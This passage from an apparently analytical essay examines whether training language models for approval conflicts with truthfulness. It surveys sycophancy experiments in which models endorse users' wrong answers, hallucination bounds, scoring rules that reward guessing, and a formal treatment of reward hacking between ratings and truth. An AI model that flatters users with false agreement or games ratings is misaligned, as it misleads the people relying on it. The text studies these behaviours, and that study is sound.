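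Human judgements provide better evidence. Annotators marked accuracy and fluency errors in the entries to a 2024 translation competition. Among the weaker systems, those with fewer errors of one kind also tended to have fewer of the other, but among the best systems this relation reversed, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. The company Unbabel tuned its system to an automatic accuracy measure. The system led the automatic rankings and the annotators found relatively few accuracy errors in its translations, but its fluency suffered and people judged other systems better overall.

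### Questions the model can already answer

If the damaged image identifies the original, a restoration program can output that original every time, with zero distortion and the right distribution of outputs. In the terms of Cohen and colleagues, the inherent uncertainty is zero, so twice that uncertainty is also zero. The theorem therefore implies no tradeoff on questions that the evidence settles, yet models also endorse errors on such questions. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on false sums. The models agreed with users who endorsed these sums, even though they rejected the same sums when the user gave no opinion.

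In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven small models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 academic subjects. They added a sentence from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B", that always named a wrong option. On average, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time.

This average combines models that can answer many of the questions with models that are guessing. The detailed results separate them. When a model rejects the user's option, three options remain, so a random guess would be right 33% of the time. The table shows the results for users who presented themselves as beginners. Its last column gives the share of correct answers among the answers that rejected the user's option.

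| Model | User's wrong option | Correct option | Another wrong option | Correct when rejecting the user's option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct | 43% | 48% | 9% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | 49% | 42% | 10% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B-Instruct | 63% | 28% | 9% | 75% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 78% | 15% | 7% | 68% |
| OPT 6.7B | 65% | 11% | 24% | 33% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51% | 15% | 33% | 31% |
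| Falcon 7B | 91% | 3% | 6% | 30% |

The last three models do no better than guessing, so their agreement is not evidence that models agree with errors they can identify. They were also trained only to predict text, without human ratings, so training for approval cannot explain their agreement. The four instruction-trained models can clearly answer many of the questions correctly. The last column may overstate how many, since a model may disagree with the user more often when it is more confident.

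An expert's opinion did not influence the models more than a beginner's. Agreement differed by less than 5 percentage points between beginners and experts in six of the seven models, and in most of them it was slightly lower for experts. This weakens a possible defense of the analogy, that the user's opinion is itself evidence and makes the answer less certain, because an expert's opinion should then have more influence. Changing "I believe" to "they believe" had a larger effect. For experts, it lowered agreement by about 14 points on average, although the claimed expertise was the same and the wording gives almost no evidence about which option is correct.

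Wang and colleagues also examined the internal processing of the Llama and Qwen models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and a technique called the logit lens converts the state after any layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. With no opinion in the prompt, Llama began to favour the correct answer at around layers 16 to 19. With a wrong opinion in the prompt, it came to favour the user's option. Copying the state of a late layer from a run without the opinion into a run with it reduced agreement with the user, and copying in the other direction induced agreement.

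Wang and colleagues conclude that the opinion overrides what the model has learned. They report that with an opinion in the prompt, Llama "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer", which suggests that it doesn't work out the right answer and then suppress it. The swaps reveal little about how the opinion has this effect, because they took place at layer 32 of Llama and layer 27 of Qwen, at or near the end of these networks, where the state almost determines the output. Even so, the four instruction-trained models had enough information to answer many of the questions correctly, so lost information does not explain all their errors.

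Attempts to reduce sycophancy support the same conclusion. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measures how far a model's agreement shifts when the wording of a prompt pushes it towards or away from a claim. Asking six models to consider what they would answer under the opposite assumption brought this shift close to zero, and the models still responded to genuine evidence. That instruction contains no facts about the question, so it could not have restored lost information. Telling a model not to be sycophantic helped less and sometimes backfired. However, a small shift shows only that a model answers consistently, and its answers could still be wrong.

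Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, distinguish giving up a correct answer under social pressure from ignoring the evidence in the prompt. They trained five models with separate rewards for the two problems, and sycophancy fell on all their measures. It also fell by up to 17 points on a different test that used forms of pressure absent from training. Models can therefore become less sycophantic without learning new facts, but these results don't show whether raters would approve of their replies as much.

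### A rating is not a distance

Blau and Michaeli's theorem is about a divergence between two distributions, although they mention average opinion scores as a common way to evaluate the perceptual quality of images. A rating of an AI reply applies to that one reply in a particular conversation. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people are more likely to prefer a reply that matches the user's views. The same correction could therefore get a low rating from the teacher and a high one from a user who already doubts the myth, and no fixed distribution of real examples would determine both ratings.

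A model can match human writing perfectly and still get poor ratings. Suppose people who answer the teacher agree 30% of the time, correct courteously 20% and correct bluntly 50%. Suppose also that raters give agreement an average of 3.4, courteous corrections 4 and blunt ones 2. A model that copies the human proportions is indistinguishable from a person, but its average rating is only 2.82.

By contrast, a model that always corrects the myth courteously gets an average rating of 4, the highest available. Its total variation distance from the human replies is 0.8, so the best possible judge could tell its replies from human ones 90% of the time. It is also perfectly truthful, because it never endorses the myth. If the ratings of agreement and courteous correction were swapped, a model would have to endorse the myth every time to get the highest approval. Whether approval and truth conflict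 here therefore depends on the ratings, not on how often humans give each reply.

Flamich and colleagues describe a special case in which an average rating does measure a distance. Let f(y) be a critic's score for text y, and average over critics:

$$D_1(Q, R) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\,\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[f(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim R}[f(y)]\,\right|\,\right]$$

Suppose f counts faults, and no critic finds any faults in text from the reference distribution R. The second term is then zero, and D₁ is the average number of faults in the system's output. The assumption is a reasonable approximation for fluency, since annotators rarely find grammatical errors in good native prose. It is a poor approximation for chatbot ratings, because raters often dislike replies that people wrote and disagree about which ones.

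Even where this special case applies, it is not enough for the theorem. The argument that the most accurate translation system cannot be perfectly natural relies on a divergence that is zero only when the distributions of outputs and real text are identical. D₁ can be zero even when they differ. For example, a system that always output the same flawless sentence would have a D₁ of zero, despite having none of the variety of real text. Under D₁, a system could be both perfectly accurate and free of faults, so a conflict need not exist.

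### What a rater sees

Blau and Michaeli's index does not depend on which output belongs to which observation. In *Conditional Perceptual Quality Preserving Image Compression*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that a compressed "3" could come back as a convincing "7" without worsening the score on this index. Similarly, a chatbot could give each user a reply meant for someone else. The overall mix of replies would still be right, but any rater who saw the prompt would object.

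Raters do see the prompt, so a conditional divergence is closer to their situation. It compares the model's replies with human replies separately for each prompt:

| | Overall divergence | Conditional divergence |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge sees | Replies only | Prompts and replies |
| Requirement for a perfect score | The right mix of replies over all prompts | The right mix of replies to each prompt |
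| Shuffling replies among prompts | Goes unnoticed | Makes the score worse |

Xu and colleagues prove that a perfect conditional score implies a perfect overall score. The converse is false, as the shuffled replies show. They also prove that the conditional version has a similar tradeoff in compression, so the analogy could still hold after switching from one divergence to the other. In experiments, they stored each digit's identity separately and used it when restoring the image. A classifier then recognised the right digit much more often than with a compressor that preserved only overall quality. Most of this improvement came from storing the identity, since accuracy rose almost as much in a version that aimed only for low squared error.

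The conditional divergence still assumes a judge with far more information than a rater has. A judge would have to see many replies to the same prompt to detect that a model gives one teacher in three the wrong kind of reply. *What makes an image realistic?* describes a program that outputs copies of its training images. Nobody could tell a single copy from a new photograph, but repetitions would appear in a large batch. As the batch grows, the judge's ability to tell the difference approaches what the KL divergence measures. But a rater typically compares only two replies to one prompt, so a model that sent every teacher the same excellent paragraph would not be rated lower for the repetition.

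### The best case for the analogy

The analogy works best when raters reward whatever sounds like an expert and the model cannot determine the answer. Suppose users ask which of two years a local bridge opened in. The model's evidence always makes one year 60% likely and the other 40%, and the earlier year is the more likely one in half of the cases. A historian who knows the answer would name the right year, but the model's most faithful reply would state the probabilities. We can measure distortion as the squared difference between the probability that a reply gives to the earlier year and the true value, which is 1 if the bridge opened that year and 0 otherwise.

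The reply that states the probabilities has an average error of 0.24, the lowest possible. Like a blurry picture, it averages the possible answers. The historian would never give such a reply, so raters who want replies like the historian's would immediately recognise that it isn't one. Naming the likelier year sounds right, and over many questions it produces the same mix of earlier and later years as the historian's replies, but the error rises to 0.40. If the judge also knows the evidence, the model must name the less likely year 40% of the time to pass, which raises the error to 0.48, exactly twice the minimum.

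All five premises hold in this example. The historian's replies are true, so they can serve both as originals and as real examples, and raters judge by resemblance to them. Questions of this kind would remain even with perfect training data. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) considers facts that follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. It proves that, in an idealised setting, a model with limited memory does best by giving high confidence to some false statements. The theorem comes from the same branch of information theory as the results on image compression, but nothing in it corresponds to perceptual quality or approval.

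The tradeoff in the example depends on how historians write. If they also gave probabilities when the records were unclear, some replies that gave probabilities would sound expert too. The tradeoff also requires that raters can't check the year, since otherwise they would penalise wrong guesses directly.

The example explains why a model might guess confidently, but not why it would agree with a user. A historian who knows the right year does not adopt a visitor's mistaken one, and an expert who hears the ten-percent myth corrects it. Raters who rewarded only resemblance to experts would penalise sycophancy whenever the model had the information to answer correctly. The example would produce sycophancy only if raters rewarded agreement itself, and that preference would create the conflict even if the model had all the information it needed.

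## When approval means sounding like human writing

Before people rate any of its replies, a language model is pretrained to predict a large collection of text. Pretraining minimises the KL divergence between the distribution of the training text and the model's distribution, so it rewards resemblance to human writing. This resemblance is the kind of approval closest to perceptual quality in the image theorem. Several theorems imply that pretraining leads to hallucinations, or plausible but false statements, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

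### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider facts that follow no pattern, such as a post about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They assume that each training document contains at most one such statement and that all these statements are true. The trained model then generates documents without a prompt. If a particular lunch is missing from the training data, nothing in the data shows whether it happened. A model can, however, learn the rules of arithmetic and work out sums it has never seen.

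The theorem concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Kalai and Vempala adapt this idea to statements. Let p(y) be the probability of statement y in real text, and g(y) its probability in the model's output. The model is calibrated if, for every z,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}\left[\,p(y) \mid g(y) = z\,\right] = z$$

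A model is calibrated if the statements it produces with probability z each have, on average, probability z in real text. This is weaker than matching real text exactly, since a model that gave every possible statement the same probability would be calibrated, though useless. To measure miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala average p over each group of statements to which the model gives about the same probability, then take the total variation distance between the result and g.

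The bound depends on how much of real text consists of facts that the training data lack. A method that Alan Turing devised estimates this share from the facts that appear exactly once. Imagine removing one document at random from the training data. Its fact disappears from the data only if no other document mentions it. If this is true of 20% of the documents, then about 20% of new documents should contain a fact that the training data lack. Kalai and Vempala call the share of facts that appear once the monofact rate. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

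$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here F is the number of true statements of the relevant kind, H is the number of plausible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. This version of the bound assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and equally likely to appear in real text.

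Suppose that 20% of 10 million lunch posts describe a lunch that no other post mentions, and that there are a million false lunches for every true one. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.0022, so a perfectly calibrated model invents a lunch in at least 19.7% of its posts. The bound is useless for birthdays because each person has one true date and only 364 false ones, which raises 300F/H to 0.82, far above the monofact rate of 0.2.

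The bound holds because about 20% of real posts describe a lunch that is missing from the training data, so at least about 20% of a calibrated model's output must describe such lunches. The training data doesn't show which of them took place, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all the new lunches the model describes are false.

No general proof could raise the bound much. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that repeats known facts 80% of the time and picks an unseen statement at random the other 20%. It would make a poor chatbot, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at most 20% of the time. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that in simulations by Miao and Kearns, changing how much of the training data was novel changed the hallucination rate as the theory predicted.

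This result resembles the image theorem but has a different cause. Here, models hallucinate because no algorithm can learn the distribution of real text from a sample that lacks some of the facts. A model that matched that distribution exactly would never hallucinate, because the real text in this setting contains only facts. In image restoration, by contrast, realism can reduce accuracy even when a program has the exact distribution of images.

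A model could avoid false statements by repeating only the lunches in its training data, but this would make its posts easier to tell from human ones. A judge who knew the training data could label a post machine-made if its lunch appeared there and real otherwise, and would be right 60% of the time. Inventing lunches in 20% of posts removes this clue, but only if the judge cannot check whether the lunches took place.

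Giving up calibration is therefore not enough to avoid hallucination unless the model also stops saying new things. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that in this framework a model that produces statements from outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not prevent this. The conclusion is less bleak than it sounds, because the framework counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training data can produce it, regardless of whether it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it said something that Wikipedia lacks. The result also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, which rules out inferring new truths from known ones.

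A model can also avoid false statements through retrieval, which means looking facts up while writing. Kalai and Vempala point out that most books and articles appear many times in the training data, so calibration does not force a model to invent references. Models may do so anyway because of limited memory, in which case a database could help even if it contained only the training data. For facts missing from the training data, the database must include outside information, and retrieval can't supply facts that the database also lacks.

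### Generating statements and judging them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It compares writing true statements with a task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier must decide whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, which contains no errors, and half are random errors.

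Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The share of false statements in the model's own output, err, then satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err_IIV is the classifier's error rate and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single threshold. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

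The inequality follows from the two kinds of mistake a classifier can make. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, which adds to the model's error rate. If it rejects true statements, the model rarely produces some things that people do say. A calibrated model must give the rejected statements, as a group, the same total probability they have in the training text. Each of them gets at most 1/|E|, so the true ones together get at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the total goes to false statements.

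For questions, |V| and |E| count the valid and false answers to one question. Suppose the training text always answers birthday questions with a date, and a model that has no information about anyone's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies all the valid statements, which are half of the test. There are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the lower bound on the model's error rate is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

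Kalai and colleagues use this inequality to derive a bound that works for birthdays. Let s be the share of training examples that answer a question which the training data answer only once, and let N be the number of examples. If the facts are random and independent of each other, then with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

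If s is 20% and there are 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated model gives a false birthday at least 18.0% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model whose error rate is at most 20.1% in this case, so the lower bound is nearly exact.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by a common factor and rescaling would improve the model's fit to the training text. Training would therefore already have made this adjustment in a sufficiently flexible model.

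Abstaining avoids the bound by making δ larger. If a model answers the birthday questions it knows and says "I don't know" to the rest, it makes no errors and δ is about 0.2, which is just enough to cancel s. But the model then resembles its training text less, because people do state those birthdays there, and it loses the one guess in 365 that would have been right. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models that fit their training text well. A program that used a calculator and a list of known answers, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, also argues that hallucinations are avoidable, since models can abstain.

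The inequality also covers errors not caused by missing facts. Older models predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model cannot use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it must be wrong at least half the time. A model that reads the whole sentence can get both right, so it doesn't need to abstain.

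### Exams that reward guessing

If abstaining prevents hallucinations, developers could train models to do it more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Guessing someone's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, of which nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. The *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), takes its title from this argument.

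If approval means the expected score on such a test, it conflicts with faithfulness to the model's own uncertainty. But this conflict comes from the scoring rule, and a different rule would remove it. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer that is right with probability q then has an expected score of

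$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if q is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then has an expected score of −1, so abstaining is better, whereas under the usual rule the same answer is worth 0.8 points.

Users get fewer correct answers when a model abstains. If a model declines every question on which it is 80% confident, and its confidence is accurate, users lose four correct answers for each error they avoid. That may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for a pub quiz. Retrieval reduces the number of uncertain cases, but under the usual scoring rule a model still does best by guessing when a search finds nothing.

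Human raters don't necessarily reward guessing the way these tests do. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF and related methods reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In those cases, training models for approval, as measured by ratings, made them more truthful than training them to imitate human text had.

### Truth and variety

A model could avoid falsehood by only ever writing "I am a language model." Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, ask whether a model can avoid falsehood and still be able to say everything that is true. They build on a theory by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in which a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings and anything outside it counts as a hallucination. The algorithm has a list of candidate languages but is not told which one is real. It receives valid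 strings one at a time, and every valid string eventually appears.

An algorithm generates in the limit if, after some finite number of examples, everything it outputs is both valid and new. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved this is possible for every countable list of candidate languages. Kalavasis and colleagues also require breadth, meaning the algorithm must eventually be able to produce every valid string it has not yet seen.

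For example, suppose the valid strings are either all the whole numbers or all of them except one, and the algorithm isn't told which. It can achieve validity by always outputting a number larger than any in the examples so far. Once the examples include a number larger than the exception, if there is one, every output will be valid. But at any point the algorithm leaves out many valid numbers.

If the algorithm also needs breadth, an adversary who chooses the order of the examples can defeat it. The adversary withholds the number 7 and shows other numbers. If the algorithm never rules out 7, it fails in the case where 7 is the exception. If it rules out 7, the adversary reveals 7 as valid and withholds another number. The adversary can repeat this forever while eventually showing every number, so the algorithm never settles on exactly the valid ones.

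Kalavasis and colleagues prove that validity and breadth are incompatible for every list of languages that is not identifiable in the limit, meaning that no algorithm is guaranteed to eventually name the right language from valid examples alone. Most lists of interest are like this, including the regular languages, one of the simplest classes in computer science. The result holds even if the examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary.

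The proof requires a way to check whether the model could produce a given string, which exists for any model that writes one token at a time. If the model had both validity and breadth, its possible outputs would be exactly the valid strings, and an algorithm could use them to identify the language. That contradicts the assumption that the list is not identifiable. If a list is identifiable, a model can achieve both.

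The standard is very strict. A model fails if it gives any probability to even one false string, or if there is even one true string it cannot produce. A model that was truthful in all but one of a billion outputs would still fail. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate, unlike the bounds for facts that appear once.

The conflict remains even if the model may miss any finite number of valid strings, at least for algorithms whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. It disappears if the model only has to cover a fraction of the language. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, describe Kleinberg and Wei's result that, for every countable list of languages, an algorithm can eventually stop producing invalid outputs while covering at least an eighth of the language in the long run. An algorithm can thus combine truth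 with considerable, but not complete, variety.

Negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid, remove the conflict. In the number example, labelling 7 as invalid would be enough. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with both valid and invalid examples, validity and breadth are achievable together for every countable list. They see this as a reason to train models on human feedback. But the theorem assumes that the labels are correct, so the feedback has to come from people who can recognise falsehoods.

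### Training text that contains errors

Real training text contains falsehoods, such as the ten-percent myth, and omits many truths. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that generation in the limit can tolerate this contamination for every countable list if and only if the share of contaminated examples tends to zero. The number of errors can still grow, for example from a thousand in the first million examples to ten thousand in the first billion, as long as their share keeps falling toward zero. If one example in a hundred is false indefinitely, the guarantee fails for some lists, however much data the algorithm gets.

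Covering a substantial part of the language is harder. Mehrotra and colleagues show that if contamination never stops, no algorithm can guarantee such coverage for every list, even if contaminated examples become extremely rare. Coverage is possible if the share of contaminated examples tends to zero and the examples arrive roughly in a standard order, such as from easy to difficult. Developers can also discard doubtful text. The resulting omissions do not prevent valid generation as long as valid examples keep arriving, but they can reduce the variety of what a model can generate.

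### Why these results concern ignorance

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proves a narrower limit than its title suggests. It treats the parts of a model as bidders competing to influence an answer. If they compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can at once report their knowledge truthfully, avoid unsupported confidence, keep every relevant part involved and give the best available answer. Karpowicz calls this limit conditional and says it is not "a proof that every model or every query must fail". The excess confidence depends on how one divides the model into parts and can accompany a correct answer, so the result does not imply any minimum rate of false statements.

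None of these theorems involves a user who wants agreement. Kalai and Vempala's model generates text without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues include questions, but their bound counts every wrong answer equally, whether or not it pleases the person who asked. The bounds also don't apply to the teacher's mistake about the brain, because corrections of the ten-percent myth appear many times in ordinary text, so even a perfectly calibrated model could get this fact right every time. Abstaining wouldn't help either, since a model that can already identify the claim as false isn't uncertain about it.

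A model may still flatter a user when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a user asks for an obscure author's birthday and adds that she thinks it is 3 May, which is wrong. The bound implies that a calibrated model will often answer such questions incorrectly, but it doesn't determine which wrong date the model will give. A model that repeated the user's date could have the same error rate as one that chose a false date at random. Whether a model repeats the user's date depends on how people in its training text respond to such guesses, and later on what raters reward.

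## When approval means a high average rating

Training on ratings rewards replies that people rate highly, whether or not a person would have written them. If approval means a high average rating, anyone who knows the ratings can calculate exactly the highest approval possible at each level of truthfulness. The calculation does not depend on missing facts or lost information, so approval and truth can conflict even if the model knows every answer.

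### The frontier between two averages

Let a(x, y) be the average rating, from 0 to 1, that people would give reply y to prompt x. Let t(x, y) be 1 if the reply is true and 0 if it endorses a false claim. When the model's evidence leaves the answer open, t(x, y) can be the probability that the reply is true. If P(x) is the probability of prompt x, a policy π has these two scores:

$$A(\pi) = \sum_x P(x) \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, a(x,y) \qquad T(\pi) = \sum_x P(x) \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, t(x,y)$$

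Both scores are linear in the policy, because each is a sum of the policy's probabilities with fixed weights. As with image restoration programs, a developer can toss a coin for each message to choose which of two policies answers it. Varying the coin's bias gives every point on the straight line between the two policies' score pairs, so the set of attainable score pairs is convex.

With finitely many prompts and replies, this set is a polygon. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which always give the same reply to the same prompt. The frontier is either a single corner or a chain of straight edges. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves this for a much wider class of problems, in which each action can affect the situations that follow. It also shows that the policies at neighbouring corners differ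 in only one situation, which for a chatbot answering single messages means the reply to one prompt. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) has a similar result for problems in which later rewards count for less.

The calculation also works if approval means the chance of beating a fixed opponent, such as the base model, because that chance is an average over the policy's replies. It does not work if approval means passing as human, which depends on how often the model gives each reply. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reward in the RLHF objective with a weighted sum of several such averages. The usual KL penalty is not linear, but it affects only which policy training selects, not the scores each policy would get.

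### When the two maxima conflict

A policy reaches the highest possible approval only if, for almost every prompt (all except a set with probability zero), it gives only replies that have the top rating for that prompt. This is because the policy's replies to one prompt don't restrict its replies to others, so giving a worse reply to one never allows a better reply to another. The same is true of the highest possible truth score. One policy can therefore reach both maxima if and only if almost every prompt has at least one reply with both the top rating and the top truth score for that prompt.

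The price of truth is the approval that a developer must give up to get the highest truth score:

$$\text{price} = \sum_x P(x)\left[\max_{y}\, a(x,y) \;-\; \max_{y \text{ most truthful}} a(x,y)\right]$$

The second maximum covers only the replies with the highest t(x, y) for that prompt. How much this restriction lowers the average rating depends on how often prompts have a conflict and how much more people like the best false reply than the best true one.

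### Three replies to the teacher

Suppose the teacher's three possible replies have these average ratings and truth scores:

| Reply | Approval | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 0.5 | 1 |
| Courteous correction | 0.7 | 1 |
| Agreement | 0.8 | 0 |

The attainable scores form a triangle with these three points as corners. Blunt correction is not on the frontier, because courteous correction is equally true and gets a higher rating. The frontier is the straight line from courteous correction to agreement:

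$$T = 1 - 10\,(A - 0.7), \qquad 0.7 \le A \le 0.8$$

Each extra 0.01 of approval reduces truth by 0.1, and complete truth reduces approval by 0.1. A researcher who compared agreement only with blunt correction would estimate the loss of approval at 0.3, which is three times too high. Measuring the loss therefore requires comparing agreement with the best-liked true reply, which current models may seldom give.

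A policy can also fall well inside the frontier. The earlier base model agrees 30% of the time, corrects courteously 40% and corrects bluntly 30%, which gives it an approval of 0.67 and a truth score of 0.7. Always correcting courteously would improve both. Random mixing can reach every point on the frontier's line but none beyond it.

A developer who cares about both goals can maximise A + wT, where w is the weight on truth. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) restates the standard result that, when policies may be random, every policy on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of this kind. In the example, the best policy always agrees if w is below 0.1 and always corrects courteously if w is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, every mixture of the two is equally good. So a small change in w can switch the best policy from one that is always false to one that is always true.

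The frontier bends when truthfulness loses more approval on some prompts than on others. Suppose half the prompts come from the teacher and half from an author whose book rests entirely on the ten-percent myth. For the author's prompt, courteous correction gets an approval of 0.5 and agreement gets 0.8. The most approved policy that is always truthful gets 0.6 on average. Agreeing with only the author raises approval to 0.75 and lowers truth to 0.5. Agreeing with the teacher as well raises approval by only another 0.05 and lowers truth to 0. A policy that seeks approval while giving up as little truth as possible would start with the false replies that gain the most approval, so it would first mislead the people most attached to their mistakes.

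Suppose the teacher's courteous correction gets a rating of 0.85 instead of 0.7, while the other ratings stay the same. Courteous correction then has both the highest rating and the highest truth score. The frontier shrinks to the single point (0.85, 1), and choosing the most truthful response no longer lowers the rating.

However, a policy that agrees 20% of the time and otherwise corrects courteously still has an approval of 0.84, just 0.01 below the maximum. Only a policy that reaches the maximum exactly is sure to be completely truthful.

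### Why approval can almost always rise while truth falls

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study a different kind of conflict. They call two objectives hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

$$A(\pi) < A(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad T(\pi) > T(\pi')$$

In other words, some change of policy raises approval and lowers truth. An objective is trivial if all policies in the set score the same on it, and two objectives are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. A pair of objectives is never hackable if either one is trivial or the two are equivalent.

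Their Theorem 1 shows that two objectives that are neither trivial nor equivalent are always hackable on any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy and all policies sufficiently similar to it. Corollary 1 applies this to the set of all random policies. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, but nothing about how actions affect later situations.

For single replies, suppose approval and truth are non-trivial objectives and the pair is not hackable. Some policy must then be best on both, since otherwise switching from a most truthful policy to a most approved one would raise approval and lower truth. Similarly, some policy must be worst on both. As a mixture of these two policies shifts from the worst toward the best, approval and truth rise together. Any other policy has the same approval as one mixture and the same truth as one mixture. If these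 are different mixtures, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one objective and loses on the other, which makes the pair hackable. Every policy must therefore match a single mixture on both objectives, so approval and truth rank all policies in the same order.

The argument applies even to raters who strongly dislike false agreement. Suppose they rate blunt correction 0.7, courteous correction 0.9 and agreement 0.1. Courteous correction is then best on both objectives and agreement is worst. Always correcting bluntly gets the same approval as a mix of 75% courteous correction and 25% agreement, but the same truth score as always correcting courteously. The mix halfway between those two is 87.5% courteous correction and 12.5% agreement. Switching to it from constant blunt correction raises approval from 0.7 to 0.8 and lowers truth from 1 to 0.875.

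To avoid this, people would have to give both corrections exactly the same rating, since they are equally true. More generally, the ratings for each prompt would have to be a rescaled copy of the truth scores. Any preference for politeness, brevity or good spelling breaks this match, so average ratings and truth are hackable in practically every realistic case.

The result still holds if we consider only highly approved policies. Corollary 2 of Skalse and colleagues covers policies within any fixed distance of the maximum, and also nearly deterministic policies. In the modified example, a policy that corrects courteously 99% of the time and bluntly 1% of the time is always truthful and has an approval of 0.8465. A policy that corrects courteously 95% of the time and agrees 5% of the time has a slightly higher approval, 0.8475, but a truth score of 0.95.

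For any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, however, Skalse and colleagues stated that every objective has a second objective that is non-trivial, not equivalent to the first and not hackable with it. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, found that this is true only if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one straight line. Visit counts record how often each policy takes each action in each situation.

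For example, the visit counts of two policies always lie on a line, and a second objective can only rank the policies in the same order (equivalent), rank them in the opposite order (hackable) or give them equal scores (trivial). The three policies that always give the same reply to the teacher do not lie on a line, so the corrected theorem applies. With ratings of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1, approval and truth are one such unhackable pair, because no switch among these three policies raises approval and lowers truth.

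A developer who chooses between a few saved versions of a model is also choosing from a finite set. The theorem guarantees only that some suitable second objective exists, not that human ratings are one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe their correction as minor. They also reprove Theorem 1 as a special case of a broader result that doesn't require linear scores.

### Two different claims

Approval and truth are hackable if some change of policy raises approval and lowers truth, and their maxima conflict if no policy is best on both. A conflict between the maxima always implies hackability, but the modified example shows that the converse is false. Changing from blunt correction to agreement raises approval from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers truth from 1 to 0, yet courteous correction is best on both.

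| Ratings for blunt correction, courteous correction and agreement | Can a change raise approval and lower truth? | Is one policy best on both? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | Yes | No |
| 0.5, 0.85, 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.7, 0.9, 0.1 | Yes, if policies can be random | Yes |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | No | Yes |

Theorem 1 therefore does not prove that the most approved policy must be untruthful. That conclusion also requires that people rate a false reply above every true one on some prompts, and only evidence about ratings can support this premise.

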